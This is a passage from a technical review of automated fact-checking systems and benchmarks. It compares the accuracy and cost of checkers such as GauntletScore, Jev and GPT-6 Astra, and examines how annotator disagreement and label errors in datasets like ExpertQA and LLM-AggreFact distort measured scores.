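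The most revealing comparison is with Reader C alone, which Hobbs and Hinson ran on a sample of 2,992 test claims.

| System | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.00% |
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.67% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.81% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.63% |

GauntletScore and Reader C differ by 0.37 points, with an interval of −0.66 to +1.37, so a single question to one frontier model may be as accurate as the whole system. The two-reader rule for contradictions makes GauntletScore less likely than Reader C to reject a supported claim, but more likely to accept an unsupported one. GauntletScore's other advantage is that it records each answer behind a verdict, which lets a reviewer inspect them.

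The system called Reader C, the expensive model, for about four in five claims, so it also saves little on those calls. A and B settled 5,911 claims without C, and their verdicts were right 98.7% of the time.

RAIM (Onofri and Di Pietro, 2026) replaces the expensive model with ten open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. According to Hobbs and Hinson's summary, it combines the ten judges' outputs by logistic regression, whose learned weights can discount a poor judge, unlike a majority vote. RAIM also uses the judges' outputs to test whether the panel is likely to beat its best member. On eight benchmarks, its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below that of a frontier judge, at about 1/64 of the price.

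### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

GauntletScore's 79.51% and GPT-6 Astra's 73.83% come from different sets of LLM-AggreFact claims, so they do not show that GauntletScore is almost six points better. Jev 1.13.0's scores on the two sets differ by nearly as much, at 73.27% on the sample of 495 claims and 78.7% on the full test set.

The two comparisons share no claims, because the 495 claims come from the development set and the 29,320 from the test set. The prompts may also have differed, and several datasets in the 495-claim sample have fewer than ten unsupported claims. Only differences between systems tested on the same claims are informative, such as those between Jev and GPT-6 Astra on that sample or between GauntletScore and its own readers.

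### Choosing a set-up

The best choice depends first on what each kind of error costs. For every thousand claims like those in the sample of 495, GPT-6 Astra would accept 36.4 fewer unsupported claims than Jev, reject 50.5 more supported ones and cost $8.88 more. If a false acceptance costs F dollars and a false rejection R dollars, GPT-6 Astra is the better choice when

36.4F > 50.5R + 8.88.

If a rejection only triggers an automatic retry costing 10 cents, GPT-6 Astra pays for itself once a false acceptance costs more than 38 cents. If each rejection takes a dollar of a reviewer's time, the break-even point is $1.63. A false acceptance will usually cost a medical or legal publisher far more than either figure, but it may cost a search engine ranking millions of snippets less than either. The calculation assumes Jev's default probability threshold for accepting a claim. A developer could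 raise that threshold to reduce false acceptances, but Jev would then reject more claims.

The number of claims matters when the fees are large compared with the cost of errors. Checking a million claims would cost about $48 with Jev, $2,920 with the cascade and $8,930 with GPT-6 Astra. Checking a thousand would cost under $9 even with GPT-6 Astra, so there is little reason to choose a checker by price. Speed can also determine the choice. In Li and colleagues' tests, the median response time was 0.15 seconds for Jev and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

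A cascade is worth building if the stronger model is clearly more accurate on the developer's own claims and the cascade beats escalating the same share of claims at random. Testing this requires labelling some of those claims, but not many. Li and colleagues estimated that with about 100 labelled examples, a cautious rule for choosing the threshold had about a 5% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy, compared with about 45% for picking the threshold with the best observed score.

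A fixed open-weight model is the safest choice for a score that others must be able to reproduce. Providers can change or withdraw hosted models, and nobody outside the company can rerun GauntletScore because its code and the identity of its readers are secret. Hosted models can also vary from day to day. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once over five runs on one dataset. The Decider, whose weights are public, gave identical answers in two runs minutes apart. FactCG and MiniCheck are smaller and can run on a developer's own hardware, but the developer should first confirm that the installed copy reproduces the published score.

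## How reliable the human labels are

A checker's accuracy is its rate of agreement with human labels, so a wrong label counts against a checker that gives the right verdict. In the SNLI and MultiNLI test data, five people labelled each pair and the majority decided, whereas each label in ExpertQA, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, comes from a single specialist. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited people with training and at least three years' work experience in one of 32 fields. These experts wrote questions, six AI systems answered with citations, and the same experts rated the support for each sentence of the answers as complete, as partial or incomplete, or as missing.

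### Disagreement about entailment

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement between annotators is only noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five NLI datasets and had 50 people rate each pair, using a slider to mark how likely the hypothesis was given the premise. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

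Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people were only making random errors around one right answer, in which case the ratings for a pair would form a single cluster. They fitted one bell curve to each pair's ratings, then a mixture of several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but in 20% of pairs a second cluster carried more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters generally improved the predictions. For example, people split over whether "swatting" something means hitting it forcefully.

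People disagreed more when they saw more context. In a separate test, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for full paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase. But tiredness should scatter the ratings rather than create a second cluster, and clustering was stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

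One source of disagreement is how much background knowledge a reader may use. Soon after the first entailment challenge, Zaenen and colleagues argued that the task's definition should limit such knowledge, while Manning argued that annotators should infer whatever they naturally would. Most later datasets followed Manning, so two careful readers can rely on different knowledge and give different labels.

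Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, separated errors from real ambiguity by collecting many more labels. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Each pair received 100 new labels. Low agreement on these pairs could not reveal careless work, so the researchers gave workers an entry test using pairs with an almost unanimous answer. About 40% failed. One in ten of the later pairs was also a hidden test, and the researchers blocked workers who scored below 75% on these.

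| Premise | Hypothesis | Five original labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

The two pairs originally received identical votes, but the first label was a mistake and the second pair is ambiguous. Extra labels can correct the mistake but can only measure the ambiguity.

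The majority label changed for 25% of the relabelled SNLI pairs and 32% of the relabelled MultiNLI pairs. These changes affect 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, and the true figures may be higher because pairs with stronger agreement were not relabelled. Such changes are likely when the original panel is small. If 60% of readers would choose one label and 40% another, the majority of five random readers will choose the less common label 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for 100 readers.

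These labels also hid how far classifiers were from human performance. A second group of 100 people labelled 200 of the pairs from each dataset. The table compares their majority labels with those of RoBERTa-large, the most accurate classifier tested.

| Agreement with | RoBERTa-large, SNLI | People, SNLI | RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | People, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 74.9% | 77.5% | 67.4% | 66.0% |
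| Majority of 100 new labels | 78.7% | 94.0% | 63.5% | 86.0% |

The classifier appears to match people on the original MultiNLI labels but is 22 points behind them on the better labels. Across the models tested, accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most annotator agreement to about 50% on those with the least. A small improvement in a benchmark score may therefore come mostly from pairs that have no settled answer.

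### An audit of fact-checking benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 14 fact-checking datasets, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They first used a language model to discard claims that were unclear without their context, then removed claims copied almost word for word from the document. This left 1,749 claims, about half of them labelled supported. The audit then had three steps:

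1. Four language models checked every claim and explained their verdicts. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 40% of the claims.
2. Three further prompts to a language model assessed whether each dissenting explanation was complete, coherent and faithful to the document. Explanations for 344 claims passed all three.
3. Two of the researchers examined each of these claims, which took about four minutes apiece. They recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable.

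The two researchers judged 117 labels wrong (6.7% of the whole set) and 159 claims ambiguous (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong. The researchers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the claims, so they reviewed many of their disagreements to separate mistakes from real ambiguity.

Missing or indirect information in the document accounted for 38% of the ambiguous claims, vague or ambiguous wording for 30%, background knowledge for 20% and numerical precision for 10%. One claim used the name "Red Devils" where the article had "United", and a football fan would know that both can mean Manchester United.

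Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims. The table shows macro-F1 and rank among nine systems.

| System | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% (1st) | 86.0% (1st) |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4% (2nd) | 81.2% (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7% (3rd) | 85.4% (2nd) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 70.8% (4th) | 82.9% (3rd) |
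| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.7% (5th) | 81.7% (4th) |

MiniCheck, the only purpose-trained checker, dropped three places, which may be partly due to the audit's design. A label could change only if it differed from a language model's verdict, so every correction moved the label towards that verdict. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to find the suspect labels out of the ranking, but other language models probably classify many claims the same way.

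The same selection affects the scores on the ambiguous claims, where o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4% against the original labels and MiniCheck had 30.9%. These claims were in the set because a language model had contradicted their labels, which alone would push similar models far below chance. Seo and colleagues suggest another explanation, that datasets label ambiguous cases differently.

Seo and colleagues stress that the 16% of wrong or ambiguous claims is not an estimate for the original datasets. They had already discarded many unclear claims and balanced the labels, and they did not inspect the claims that passed the automatic steps. A mismatch with a language model's label also does not show that a human label is wrong. When Rao and colleagues prepared ThinkCheck's training data, GPT-4o-mini's labels differed from about 21% of the human labels, and they did not investigate which labels were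 right.

### Checkers that agree on average but not on claims

Two checkers can agree with the human labels about equally often and still disagree with each other. Godbole and Jia compared the claims that GPT-4 Turbo (76.2% average balanced accuracy) and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (77.4%) rejected. On five of 14 datasets, counting RAGTruth as four, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one checker were rejected by both. If each checker rejected 100 claims, they would have at most 66 in common. A developer studying a system's errors would therefore see a substantially different set with each checker.

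The choice of checker also affects conclusions about the systems being checked. On the interview summaries where GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims, a smaller MiniCheck model with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2 points. On datasets with output from at least six systems, for 26% of system pairs, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about whether the two differed significantly. Bespoke-MiniCheck was wrong for 20% of pairs, but neither checker reversed a significant difference.

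Godbole and Jia assume that the human labels are accurate and name this as a limitation. The audit by Seo and colleagues suggests that ambiguity explains some of the disagreement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear claims but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. When they differ on a clear claim, one must be wrong, so checker error is also common.

### How label errors cap a perfect checker

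Suppose a checker is always right. Let a be the share of claims labelled "supported" that are really unsupported, and b the share of claims labelled "unsupported" that are really supported. The checker will appear to fail on exactly these claims, so its measured balanced accuracy is

1 − (a + b) / 2.

Labelling errors distort a checker's measured accuracy most when one label is rare. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are really supported, and annotators mislabel 5% of each kind. They mark 45 supported claims as unsupported and 5 unsupported claims as supported. The "unsupported" class then has 95 + 45 = 140 claims, almost a third of which are supported. A perfect checker accepts 855 of the 860 claims labelled "supported" (99.4%) but rejects only 95 of the 140 labelled "unsupported" (67.9%). Its balanced accuracy is 83.6%, although 95% of the labels are correct.

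| Share of labels that are wrong | 50% of claims really supported | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.1% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 74.4% |

The table gives the highest expected balanced accuracy for a perfect checker. A system can score above this cap only by reproducing the annotators' errors, which it might learn to do from training on labels made the same way. The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely for both kinds of claim and that every claim has a right answer. Ambiguous claims would therefore make the cap uncertain.

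### Why ExpertQA scores stay near 60%

The five leading systems on LLM-AggreFact all score about 60% on ExpertQA, where guessing gives 50%. This could be because the claims are hard, the labels are wrong, or the experts meant something different by "support". The kinds of errors the systems make help test these explanations. The figures for the first three systems come from Hobbs and Hinson, and those for GPT-4 Turbo come from Godbole and Jia, who used the development set.

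| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 70.1% | 51.3% | 60.7% |
| Reader B | 63.2% | 57.3% | 60.3% |
| GauntletScore | 60.5% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68% | 53% | 60.5% |

Difficulty is the weakest explanation for the ExpertQA scores, because they have barely changed since 2024 even though much stronger models have raised the best average over all the datasets by about four points.

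If the experts had applied an unusual but consistent standard of support, a model should be able to learn it from examples. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, trained models on 13,322 labelled claims, including 4,442 from ExpertQA. The best macro-F1 on ExpertQA was 61.8%, compared with 90.5% on LFQA and over 80% on two other datasets in the training mix. The models could not learn what determines the ExpertQA labels from the claims and evidence they received.

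The experts may have used information the models lacked. Li and colleagues examined 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made on seven datasets and attributed 66% to missed details and 26.8% to a difference in information. Annotators could read a whole web page and the earlier sentences of an answer, while the model received only an extract. Malaviya and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The experts had usually accepted the ExpertQA claims that an entailment classifier accepted, but the classifier also rejected many claims that the experts had accepted.

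The 26.8% includes 11.2% that Li and colleagues classed as label problems, but those judgements can also be wrong. In their example, the annotators accepted the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the passage, by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign 24 years earlier, which gives 2002. Li and colleagues considered the claim impossible to conclude from this evidence, but the label is at least defensible, although the passage does not name the tournament.

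Label errors clearly contribute to the low scores on ExpertQA. Of the 100 ExpertQA claims in the audit's sample, 50 were originally labelled unsupported. After the audit, 29 were labelled unsupported, 57 supported and 14 ambiguous. On the cleaned sample, o1 had a macro-F1 of 83.8% and MiniCheck 78.8%, and ExpertQA was no longer the lowest-scoring dataset for either model.

Still, errors on this scale would not limit a perfect checker to 60%. Even if 21 of the 50 "unsupported" labels were wrong and all the "supported" ones were right, it would score (100 + 58) / 2 = 79%. On the full test set, where 80% of the labels are "supported", a random error rate of 16% would limit a perfect checker to about 61%. But that checker would accept 99% of the claims labelled "supported" and catch only 23% of the others, while real checkers accept far fewer of the first group and catch far more of the second.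 Label errors alone could explain GauntletScore's results only if about 40% of the labels were wrong. Malaviya and colleagues agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time on most of the properties they checked, though they could see the experts' answers while judging.

The audit's filter had also removed unclear claims, and in a trial it rejected 63 of 100 claims from ExpertQA. Unclear claims can't be the whole explanation either, because the filter rejected 68 of 100 from LFQA and 85 of 100 from RAGTruth, on which the leading checkers score close to 90%.

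The most likely explanation is that some labels are wrong and others are based on text that the checkers never receive. Two people could test this by relabelling a random sample of ExpertQA claims using only the supplied evidence. If the leading checkers agreed with the new labels much more often than with the old ones, the old labels would be the problem. Until someone does this, a one-point difference on ExpertQA is poor evidence that one checker is better than another.

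### Labels that depend on the source

Even correct labels can make a poor test if they depend on where a claim came from. In the benchmark that Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues built, all the contradicted claims come from SciFact and all the claims without enough evidence come from CliniFact. A rule that labels every SciFact claim "supported" and every CliniFact claim "not enough evidence" would be right on 1,321 of the 2,035 claims (64.9%) without using the evidence, which is far more accurate than their entailment classifier. The models had no chance to learn this rule, but these results still can't show whether a low score on contradictions is due to contradictions in general or to something particular to SciFact.

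LLM-AggreFact has a milder form of this problem, because 92% of the claims in RAGTruth are supported but only 23% of those in REVEAL are. A rule that gives each claim the most common label in its dataset would have a balanced accuracy of 69.2% on the pooled test claims. The leaderboard scores each dataset separately, which reduces the rule's balanced accuracy to 50%.

### Small classes

Scoring each dataset separately gives imprecise estimates for those with very few unsupported claims. AggreFact-CNN has only 57, so the 95% interval for GauntletScore's balanced accuracy there runs from 69.8% to 83.0%. Narrowing the interval to about two points either way would take nearly 600 unsupported claims.

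Each wrong label among the 57 can also move a checker's score on the dataset by almost a point. The audit cut the number of claims labelled unsupported in its AggreFact-CNN sample from 47 to 21. That sample was filtered, so the proportion may not hold for the test set, but anyone relying on a checker's lead on AggreFact-CNN could recheck all 57 labels in a few hours.

### Public test labels

The test labels of LLM-AggreFact are public. Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that the models inside GauntletScore may have been trained on them, and that this applies to every system on the leaderboard. GauntletScore's own rules do not appear to be overfitted to the development claims used to choose them, since the system scored 80.07% on those claims, 79.26% on fresh ones and 79.51% on the test set. These scores do not show whether the underlying models had already seen the test labels.

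The low ExpertQA scores are some evidence against wholesale memorisation, because a model that had memorised the test labels would do well there too. Corrected labels offer a more direct check, because a model that has memorised a benchmark will reproduce its mistakes. Unusually high agreement with the original, wrong labels would be a warning sign. A new test set with private labels would avoid the problem, provided that several people label each claim from the same text the checker receives.
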